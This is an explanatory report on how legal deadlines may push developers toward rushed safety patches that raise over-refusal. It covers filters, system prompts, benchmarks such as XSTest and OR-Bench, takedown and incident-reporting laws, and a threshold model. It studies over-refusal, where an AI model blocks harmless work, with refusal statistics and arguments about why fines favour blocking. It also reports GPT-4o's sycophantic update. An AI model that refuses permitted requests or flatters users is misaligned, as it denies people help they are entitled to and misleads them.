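# Regulatory deadlines, rushed safety patches and over-refusal in deployed AI models

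## What is a safety patch, and what two errors can it make?

A safety patch is a change that a developer makes to a deployed AI system to stop a harmful behaviour, such as a chatbot giving out a recipe for a nerve agent or a coding assistant being willing to write an attack on a bank. The patch might be a new sentence in the chatbot's instructions, a filter that screens what users type, or another round of training. Each of these changes which requests the system answers and which it refuses. The change can lead to over-refusal, where the system refuses or blocks a harmless request, or harmful compliance, where it carries out a request it should have refused.

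Laws and regulators increasingly give online services only hours or days to deal with harmful content, and some now demand quick changes to AI models as well. There is little direct evidence that a deadline has caused over-refusal in a model, though it is plausible that a developer with two days will ship a worse patch than one with two months.

### Where a patch can go

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program written in the Python programming language. The question is harmless but contains an alarming verb. It passes through several pieces of software before the programmer gets an answer, and a developer can patch each of them.

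A request usually goes through an input filter first. This may be a word list, a fixed rule or a classifier, which is a small AI system that scores text for a particular danger. The filter blocks text that scores above its threshold. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs classifiers on every request to its Fable 5 model, and most blocked requests can go to a less capable model instead. An engineer can add a word to a list or lower a threshold in an afternoon, and undo the change just as quickly.

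Training a new classifier takes weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June, after Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. By 30 June the company had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. A less urgent revision of the biology classifier took "several weeks", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, collected comments from internal and external experts, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged dangerous material.

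If the filter lets the question through, the software combines it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and the user normally never sees. The prompt is plain text, so patching it takes about as long as writing the new instructions. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, began to flatter users and endorse their worst impulses. The fault was sycophancy, not over-refusal, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the repair unusually precisely. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and staff changed the system prompt late that night. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Developers can undo an edit like this by pasting the old text back.

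But a system prompt edit protects only the product that uses it. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got somewhat worse at conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its own website, claude.ai. Other companies reach the same models through the API, an interface for programmers, so that update doesn't help them. Anthropic also found that a later model, Opus 5, handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API with no system prompt.

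Developers can also change the model itself through refusal fine-tuning, which is further training on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers they prefer. This training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that share wording with harmful ones. It is also the slow route. A new version of ChatGPT's model goes through automated test sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations and a trial on a small share of users, and OpenAI had shipped only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The flattering update got through all of these checks, in part because no launch test measured flattery. A trained change is also hard to undo on its own, because each update bundles many adjustments and a rollback to an earlier version removes the good ones along with the bad. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering update took around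 24 hours.

An output filter may then check the draft answer before the user sees it. It takes as long to build or adjust as an input filter. Checking the answer helps with the Python question because a reply full of terminal commands looks nothing like advice on murder.

Finally, account rules set who may use which version of the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, the numbers that training produces. The public gets Fable, with strict filters, and vetted organisations get Mythos, with looser ones. A company can change such a rule quickly if it already knows who its users are. In June 2026, when the export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody until 1 July. The suspension blocked every harmless request,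 but no over-refusal benchmark would record that.

On these timelines, a developer with one day can edit a word list, a threshold or a system prompt, suspend access, or roll back to an earlier version. Rolling back only helps if the earlier version lacked the fault. Retraining anything and testing the result properly takes longer.

### The two errors and their rates

| | System refuses | System answers |
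|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | Over-refusal (false positive) | Correct |
| **Harmful request** | Correct | Harmful compliance (false negative) |

Each error has its own rate. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write them as conditional probabilities:

- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)
- harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

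The over-refusal rate is a share of harmless requests and the harmful compliance rate is a share of harmful ones, so neither rate determines the other. A developer who tests a patch only on harmful requests therefore learns nothing about over-refusal. The table simplifies slightly, because a model can also answer a hateful question by correcting its premise, which Al Hasan and Biswas count as safe even though the model did not refuse.

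If a filter's quality stays the same, lowering its threshold lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately lowers the threshold and calls the extra blocked requests a "safety margin". A better filter can reduce over-refusal without weakening the protection. After the weeks of work on the biology classifier, biology requests fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often in Anthropic's own testing, while the classifier still generally triggered on harmful material. Changing a threshold is faster than improving a filter, which is one reason to suspect that rushing makes over-refusal more likely.

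### Base rates

Most people who ask a chatbot about poisons or hacking probably mean no harm, and that alone can mean most refusals are of harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's published safety results, reports that the model handled 99.78% of harmful requests acceptably and refused 0.23% of harmless ones on sensitive subjects.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system receives a million requests on such subjects, that one in a thousand is harmful, and that every acceptable response to a harmful request is a refusal. The system refuses about 998 of the 1,000 harmful requests and answers 2. It also refuses about 2,298 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 70% of its roughly 3,300 refusals are mistakes. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the same system's share of mistaken refusals drops to about 19%.

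Small changes in the rate matter for the same reason. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, refused 0.05% of harmless requests, which would be about 500 in that million. A patch that raised a system's rate from 0.05% to 0.23% would add about 1,800 wrongful refusals. On a test of 250 harmless questions, the same patch would add about half a refusal on average, so the developer would probably not notice the change.

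### How researchers measure over-refusal

Models rarely refuse ordinary questions, so researchers write harmless questions that resemble unsafe ones. The best-known collection, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), contains 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with an innocent second meaning, some ask about violence in a video game, and some ask for a definition or a historical fact. The team made small edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, so that "kill a Python process" is paired with "kill a person". This paired test set can detect both a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything.

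The 2023 results are dated, but they include something close to a controlled test of a patch. Meta had released its Llama 2 chat model with a system prompt that emphasized safety. With that prompt, the model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without it, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. The prompt made little difference on the unsafe questions. The model fully refused 99.5% of them with it and 97.5% without it, and never fully complied. On these questions, then, the prompt mostly added over-refusal, and Meta withdrew it after this and other criticism. A guardrail prompt produced a better trade-off in a small model from the French company Mistral, raising full refusals of unsafe questions from 23.5% to 87.5% and of safe ones from 0.8% to 9.6%.

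Röttger and colleagues suspect that models had learned to refuse requests containing words such as "kill", whatever the request meant. Such words can be called refusal triggers. They also warn that XSTest can reveal a weakness but that a good score proves little, because every question is a single English sentence. Good scores soon became common, and by 2024 the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could answer nearly all of the safe questions.

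Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore automated the writing in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, produce 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. After removing duplicates, they had it rewrite each prompt as five harmless ones that still sound harmful. A panel of three other models voted on each rewrite, and the researchers kept only those that a majority judged safe. The panel wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts, but this adds few errors to the finished set when most candidates are harmless. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are harmful, the panel keeps 864 harmless prompts and 16 harmful ones, so under 2% of the set is mislabelled.

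The result was 80,000 harmless prompts, plus 600 harmful ones as a check. A hard subset contains about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Selecting prompts this way inflates the subset's refusal rates. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset and 73% of the full set. Neither rate measures how often real users were refused.

When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected around 35% more of the harmful prompts and around 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large rejected about 20% more of the harmful prompts and 10% more of the harmless ones. The trade-off between blocking harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones evidently varies by model, even with the same patch. Across their 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank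 correlation of 0.89). However, the 2026 audit of 21 models by Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relation between the two errors.

### Who decides what counts as a refusal

Röttger and colleagues labelled every answer by hand, which is slow, so they also tried two faster methods. One searched for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and the other used GPT-4 as a judge model, which reads each question and answer and assigns a label. For Llama 2 with its system prompt, the rate of full and partial refusals on safe questions was 59.6% by hand labelling, 48.4% by phrase-matching and 36% by GPT-4. Phrase-matching counted "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. GPT-4 missed most partial refusals and refused to label 11 of the Mistral model's worst answers. All three methods ranked the models in the same order.

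Judges have since improved. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, instructed their judge to separate real compliance from "pseudo-compliance", meaning partial refusals and overcautious replies, and it agreed well with human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Harmful compliance is harder to label. When Al Hasan and Biswas ran two judges from different model families, the over-refusal rates they measured correlated at 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On a hate-speech test, one judge put the harmful compliance rate of Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter version at 0.11% and the other put it at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial help or wrapped help in disclaimers. A developer in a hurry can therefore trust a measured over-refusal rate more than a measured harmful compliance rate,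 but a regulator is more likely to ask about harmful compliance.

The measured over-refusal rate also depends on which layers of a product the test questions pass through. Cui and colleagues ran their main comparison without system prompts, so it could not have detected a patch to a product's system prompt. In Anthropic's tests, the Mythos 5.1 model rarely over-refused, but the filters around the public version still blocked some harmless uses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the same difficulty for outside testers of Fable 5. The testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and published one score that included the weaker model's substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

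### What a deadline could change

Anthropic has said that time pressure shaped one of its safeguards. For requests about building advanced language models, it first gave Fable 5 safeguards that users could not see. Visible safeguards invite probing, so they must be robust, which "takes time to get right", and the company wanted to ship quickly. It later called this the wrong tradeoff, in a statement that Willison reproduces. The pressure came from the company's own launch, not from a regulator's deadline. Does a legal deadline similarly affect which patch a developer chooses, how well the developer tests it, or where the threshold ends up?

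## Which legal deadlines reach AI systems, and what must be done in time?

A legal deadline can directly rush a safety patch only if it requires a company to change its AI system. Most deadlines now in force give a company hours to delete a post or days to file a report, but don't require it to change the model that caused the problem. A few laws set a date from which a whole product must comply. China has come closest to regulating how quickly a developer must retrain a model.

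| Rule | Time allowed | What the company must do | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG (Germany, mostly replaced in 2024) | 24 hours or 7 days | Remove unlawful posts | Large social networks |
| Terrorist content regulation (EU) | 1 hour | Remove an item after an official order | Hosting services |
| Take It Down Act (US) | 48 hours | Remove intimate images shared without consent | Platforms |
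| Amended IT Rules (India) | 3 hours, or 2 for intimate images | Remove unlawful content | Platforms and other intermediaries |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | 2, 10 or 15 days | Report a serious incident | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| SB 53 (California) | 24 hours or 15 days | Report a critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models |
| Digital Services Act duties for ChatGPT (EU) | By January 2027 | Assess and reduce risks | OpenAI |
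| Ban on AI sexual images without consent (EU) | From 2 December 2026 | Have adequate safeguards | AI providers; a narrower ban covers deployers |
| S. 9051-B (New York) | From 1 January 2027 | Keep twelve chatbot features from minors | Chatbot operators |
| Draft measures (China, April 2023, never in force) | 3 months | Retrain the model | Providers of generative AI services |
| Final measures (China, since August 2023) | "Promptly" | Stop the output and correct the model | Providers of generative AI services |

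### Hours to remove an item

An early example is Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG), which gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove a manifestly unlawful post and generally seven days to deal with a less obvious one. Fines could reach €50 million, mainly for networks whose complaint handling failed systematically. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, replaced most of NetzDG in 2024 and sets no fixed deadline for removing posts.

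EU law sets a much shorter deadline for terrorist content. Since June 2022, a service that hosts users' material has had one hour to remove or block an item after a national authority orders it to. Persistent failure can cost up to 4% of worldwide turnover. In one respect the rule is less demanding than NetzDG, which required the network to make the legal judgment itself. Here the authority has already judged the item, so the service only has to find it and take it down.

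The US Take It Down Act also leaves the judgment to the platform. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the Act's requirements for platforms on 19 May 2026. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) explains that a platform must remove an intimate image shared without consent, whether real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request. It must also remove any identical copies it knows of. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement of the person's good-faith belief that there was no consent. Penalties are $53,088 per violation, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*.

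The Act covers services that mainly carry their users' content, such as social media, messaging and gaming services. It probably doesn't cover an image generator that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it. If the user then posts the picture on a social network, the network has 48 hours to delete it, but the takedown duty doesn't stop the generator from making the same picture again.

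India's rules cover both posted images and the tools that generate them. The government published amendments on 10 February 2026 that cut the time for obeying a government or court order from 36 hours to three, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). The amendments also cut the time for acting on a person's complaint about intimate images from 24 hours to two, during which the platform has to decide for itself whether the complaint is valid.

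Under the same amendments, services that offer tools for making synthetic media must stop users from generating unlawful material, including non-consensual intimate images, false documents, deceptive portrayals of real people, and realistic depictions of explosives or arms. A service that fails to take such precautions risks losing its legal immunity for what its users do. These requirements took effect on 20 February, ten days after publication.

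Ten days is long enough to extend a word list, lower a threshold or rewrite a system prompt, but Anthropic's classifiers took weeks. These timelines suggest that a company without a suitable filter on 10 February had little choice about which kind of patch to ship, but they don't show how many harmless requests such filters went on to block. Regulators can also set a deadline by individual notice, as India did a month earlier when it gave X 72 hours to respond about its chatbot Grok.

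### Days to report an incident

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 set deadlines of similar length, but these are for reporting a problem to the authorities, so a company can meet them without having fixed anything.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate "without delay" and take corrective action, but the Act sets no number of days for this.

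While investigating under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wants to experiment with a faulty model's settings right away should therefore send a short notice first. Draft guidance from the European Commission also covers deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. They must inform the provider "immediately", which under the guidance means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

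These deadlines apply to few AI systems for now. Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even then, a general-purpose chatbot may not count as high-risk.

The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate code of practice, which they can choose to sign. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its deadlines:

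- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the reports must cover corrective actions and the root cause. The schedule allows for a repair that takes months.

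SB 53, in force since January 2026, binds frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, CalMatters (2025) reported. The law focuses on catastrophes, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most faults that developers fix with safety patches would never lead to a report. Few companies would have to file one either, since the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

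A developer may still prefer to fix a fault before reporting it, since it is more comfortable to tell a regulator that a fault has been fixed than that it is being investigated. Reporting deadlines could therefore indirectly lead developers to rush a patch, but neither law requires them to do so.

### Dates from which a product must comply

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA, because it can search the web and had at least 45 million reported monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). It must assess and reduce the service's risks in areas including illegal content, minors, mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights. The DSA allows fines of up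 to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The designation gives OpenAI four months to examine the service, choose its own measures and justify them, but doesn't require it to fix any particular behaviour. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images without consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added both bans and was published on 24 July, giving companies a little over four months to comply. Violations carry the Act's highest penalties, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

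An app built to undress people in photographs is illegal outright. For an ordinary image generator the ban is conditional. The provider breaks the law if both of these are true:

1. Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the prohibited images without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

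The regulation's preamble lists examples of safeguards, including refusal training, safe prompt design, content filters and usage restrictions. The provider may choose among these, which are much the same parts that can be patched in any chatbot. The regulation does not specify how many days a provider has to correct reported misuse.

A regulator can set a specific deadline. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, can find a company in breach and order it to comply "within a reasonable period". If the company is late, the office can impose penalties for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Before issuing the order, the office must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company may offer commitments instead. Such an order would set a real deadline for changing a deployed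 system, but the company would have time to prepare during the procedure leading up to it.

New York's new chatbot law is stricter about results. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*), and it takes effect 65 days later, on 1 January 2027, although companies could follow the bill from January 2026. The law's text, *S. 9051-B* (New York State Senate, 2026), forbids operators to provide minors with twelve "unsafe" features. These include obvious dangers, such as promoting suicide or drug abuse, but also ordinary chatbot behavior: flattery, personal opinions, unprompted questions about feelings, and the use of personal information shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

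The law applies to the operator, meaning whoever provides the chatbot to the user. A bookshop that uses a licensed model in its own chat window may be an operator, though a narrow exemption covers some customer-service bots. The bookshop usually can't retrain the model, but it can write a system prompt, add a filter or turn off the chatbot's memory.

A chatbot could break this law by giving a child a useful safety warning. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts in it. Brinsa reports that the law may stop the chatbot from using what the child said to warn them. If an operator switched off memory to comply, the missing warning would result from the breadth of the rule rather than a careless patch, and another six months of engineering wouldn't make the warning lawful. The law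 also affects adults, because an operator must offer the restricted version until it has established by an approved method that the user is not a minor.

Business groups objected to this breadth before the governor signed the bill. The Business Council of New York State wrote that it "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The council is an interested party, and its prediction can't be tested yet because the law has not taken effect.

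### China's three-month draft

In April 2023 the Chinese government published draft rules for generative AI services that included a deadline for changing a model. Article 15, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), required providers to filter prohibited output that they found or users reported. It also required them to use further training or similar methods within three months to prevent the model from generating that content again.

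It was fairly sensible for the draft to give retraining the longer deadline, since retraining is slower. The three months allowed also roughly matched how often OpenAI was shipping major updates to GPT-4o. A large volume of prohibited output would have caused problems, since each new piece would presumably have started another three-month deadline.

If a provider refused to make corrections, or the case was serious, the authorities could suspend the service and fine the provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. For a large company, the suspension would have been the greater threat.

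The final measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, dropped the three-month deadline. Article 14, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires a provider that discovers illegal content to "promptly" stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. It isn't clear that this is more lenient, because a provider can no longer cite a rule that allows three months. The authorities can also order corrections "in a set period of time" and suspend the service if the provider refuses, so they may still set deadlines case by case.

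### China's test for both errors

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets basic safety requirements that providers can test their generative AI services against. It also supports the government's filing and testing of those services. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), cautions that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies release models.

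The standard's main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously induce illegal or "unhealthy" content. It then adds that "all other questions shall be answered". An appendix, marked as a reference method, turns this into a test:

1. The provider builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and updates both at least monthly.
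2. Staff draw at least 300 questions at random from each bank and check the responses by hand.
3. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of the questions it should answer.

The two question banks work much like a paired test set, although the standard doesn't require the harmless questions to resemble the harmful ones. The provider must organise a new in-house assessment after an important model update, so a patch made by retraining should trigger another test with both banks.

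The 5% limit is loose, however, and 300 questions can't measure it precisely. A model that wrongly refuses 15 of 300 harmless questions just passes. The uncertainty around that result can be worked out with Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions. With an observed rate p = 15/300 = 0.05, a sample size n = 300 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

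= (0.0564 ± 0.0255) / 1.0128

≈ 3.1% to 8.1%

The true over-refusal rate on questions of this kind could therefore be as low as about 3% or as high as about 8%. This range assumes the 300 questions were drawn at random from a very large pool, and it would be narrower for a provider that cared only about the 500 questions in its own bank. A model with a true rate of 6% would pass about 28% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% would fail about 15% of the time.

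The test is also poor at detecting a patch that makes a good model worse. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 0.5% of such questions and a hurried patch raises this to 4%. Users would get eight times as many mistaken refusals, but the model would still have about an 85% chance of passing. The standard would catch a disastrous patch, but to detect a less severe decline, a provider has to compare results before and after the change on far more questions.

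The standard's list of risks includes terrorism, obscenity and ethnic hatred, but also inciting people to "overthrow the socialist system", harming the national image and undermining national unity. A refusal to criticise the Communist Party could therefore count as correct in this test and as over-refusal in a test written elsewhere. But the standard also requires a bank of questions that the model should answer, with at least 20 each on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refused to discuss politics at all would probably fail. A Chinese developer has to separate permitted political questions from forbidden ones, which is harder than blocking the whole subject and difficult to do in a hurry.

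### Which rules count a wrongful refusal?

Most of the other rules don't penalize blocking too much. The Take It Down Act goes furthest, protecting platforms from liability when they remove an image in good faith, even if it later turns out to have been lawful, according to the National Law Review. Failing to remove an image that the Act covers can cost a platform $53,088. Researchers disagree about whether platforms respond by removing more lawful images.

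European takedown rules give affected users some recourse. Germany amended NetzDG in 2021 to add a procedure for contesting decisions, and the EU's terrorist content regulation requires hosting services to handle complaints and restore material they removed by mistake. India's amendments exclude good-faith editing and ordinary educational material from their definition of synthetic media, but add no penalty for blocking such content.

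A refusal could in principle be a reportable incident under the EU AI Act, because the Act counts harm that a system causes "indirectly". If a high-risk medical system wrongly refused to answer and a patient died, the provider might have to report it. An ordinary refusal of a harmless question would not qualify.

New York's law exempts customer-service bots and research or technical assistants from the twelve restrictions, but only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". This gives their operators a reason to make them refuse every off-topic question, however innocent.

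The EU's ban on sexual images treats harmless uses with more care. Its preamble justifies the interference with free expression on the grounds that the ban is narrow, and the regulation leaves out cartoonish bodies, images made with consent, virtual clothes-fitting and medical images such as mammograms. A developer could turn those exceptions into the harmless half of a paired test set. But the law doesn't require such a test, and a generator that refused to draw any people would comply.

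ChatGPT's new duties under the DSA could matter more. OpenAI must consider fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information, and must give particular consideration to how its measures to reduce other risks affect those rights. If a new filter stopped ChatGPT from answering ordinary questions about abortion or drug safety, the Commission could treat this as a risk that OpenAI had failed to manage. The DSA sets no acceptable rate for such refusals, and OpenAI's first risk assessment for ChatGPT as a designated service is not yet due.

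The Chinese standard is therefore the only one of these rules with a numerical limit on over-refusal, and a quick patch can avoid even that limit. The appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. At least 200 keywords must cover each of eight risks that the standard groups under "socialist core values", and at least 100 must cover each of nine kinds of discrimination. Providers must also screen what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means. But the refusal test examines the model's behaviour, and providers must reassess after important updates to the model. Read literally, these rules would let a provider add fifty words to its input filter and block thousands of harmless questions over a weekend without having to repeat the 300-question test.

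## Why might a short deadline raise the number of errors?

A deadline backed by a fine can affect a safety patch in two ways. The fine makes it more expensive to miss a harmful request, which gives the developer a reason to lower the threshold for refusing requests. With little time, the developer may also ship a filter that is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A large fine with a generous deadline lowers the threshold but leaves time to build a good filter, while a two-day deadline with a trivial fine mostly hurts the filter's quality.

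### How a fine moves the threshold

Suppose a filter estimates that a request has probability p of being harmful, and the developer must either block it or answer it. Let C_FP be the cost to the developer of blocking a harmless request (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of answering a harmful one (a false negative). If correct decisions cost nothing, then:

- expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_FP
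- expected cost of answering = p × C_FN

Blocking is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

block when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a harmful request and blocking an innocent one are equally bad, the developer should block only requests that are more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrongful block, the developer should block any request with more than a 1/51 chance of being harmful, or about 2%. It would then be sensible to block a request that was 97% likely to be innocent.

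Under the US Take It Down Act, a missed image could plausibly cost a platform 50 times as much as a wrongful removal, because the Act sets a $53,088 penalty for a miss and protects good-faith removals. If, for illustration, the FTC penalized one failure in a thousand and a wrongful removal cost the platform a dollar of goodwill, a miss would cost about $53 on average. The platform would then save money by removing any image with more than about a 2% chance of being illegal.

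The rule counts only how much an error harms the developer, which can differ a lot from how much it harms everyone else. If a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller, most of the harm falls on the nurse and the patient, and if it helps somebody write a phishing email, most of it falls on the victims. A fine for misses gives the developer a reason to consider the phishing victims but not the nurse. A law that also penalized wrongful refusals would push the threshold back up.

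The consequences of missing a harmful request can also get worse without any new law. Anthropic gave the cybersecurity classifiers around Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors.

The deadline itself matters because it removes the option of waiting. A moderator who is unsure about a post can ask a lawyer, and a developer who is unsure about a type of request can ask experts to go through examples. Once time runs out, they have to decide the cases they are still unsure about, and with a 2% threshold they will block nearly all of them.

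### How lost time worsens the filter

In a simple model of a filter, the scores it gives to harmless requests form a bell curve, and the scores of harmful requests form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The filter's separation, d, is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. Even a good filter's curves, which are far apart, overlap a little, so any threshold produces some errors.

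If the harmless curve is centred on 0 and the harmful one on d, a threshold t gives:

- over-refusal rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- harmful compliance rate = Φ(t − d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Suppose the developer can miss at most 5% of harmful requests, which fixes the threshold at t = d − 1.645. A carefully built filter with a separation of d = 4 then wrongly blocks about 0.9% of harmless requests, while one built in a hurry, with d = 3, blocks about 8.8%.

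If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, each filter blocks 950 of those. The careful filter also blocks about 9,250 harmless requests, and the hurried one blocks about 87,600. A regulator who tested the filters only on harmful requests would see no difference between them.

The same formulas also give the separate effect of lowering the threshold. The table lists the over-refusal rate for each filter under two limits on misses.

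| | At most 5% missed | At most 1% missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful filter (separation 4)** | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| **Hurried filter (separation 3)** | 8.8% | 25% |

Tightening the limit multiplies the careful filter's over-refusal by about five, and losing a unit of separation multiplies it by about nine. A developer facing both at once blocks a quarter of harmless requests.

All of these numbers are illustrative, and the result depends mainly on the invented drop in separation from 4 to 3. If haste reduced the separation only to 3.8, over-refusal at the 5% limit would rise from 0.9% to about 1.6%. The share of harmful requests matters less, since it hardly changes the number of wrongful refusals. The bell curves are also a simplification, because a security tester's request can have exactly the same wording as an attacker's, and extra time spent on a text filter wouldn't separate the two.

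The fixed 5% limit is more realistic than it may look, because China's national standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. But a developer might hold the cost ratio fixed instead, and block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/51. Bayes' rule then determines the threshold. The odds that a request is harmful start at 1 to 999, and a score of x multiplies them by exp(dx − d²/2). Setting the result equal to odds of 1 to 50 gives:

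t = d/2 + ln(999/50)/d

Under this rule, the careful filter wrongly blocks 0.3% of harmless requests and misses 10.5% of harmful ones. The hurried filter wrongly blocks 0.6% and misses 31%. Haste now increases both errors, but mainly harmful compliance. So the theory predicts that rushed patches over-refuse when someone checks the miss rate and nobody checks wrongful refusals, not in every case.

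A filter that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones gives every request the same 0.1% chance of being harmful, so the developer can only answer everything or block everything. Blocking everything is the better choice once answering a harmful request is more than 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 fits this pattern, since the company couldn't check users' nationality and breaching the export controls would presumably have had very serious consequences.

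### The case for speed

The main argument for short deadlines is that harmful content can spread while a platform deliberates. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined records of real removals with a simulated social network to estimate how much such delays matter.

The records came from a public EU database in which platforms explain their moderation decisions. The team took about half a million removals from 2024 that five platforms had labelled as illegal content, and measured the time from posting to removal. Average delays, estimated by fitting an exponential curve, were about 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. YouTube's average mostly reflects copyright, which accounted for 92% of its removals, and its average for hate speech was 12 days.

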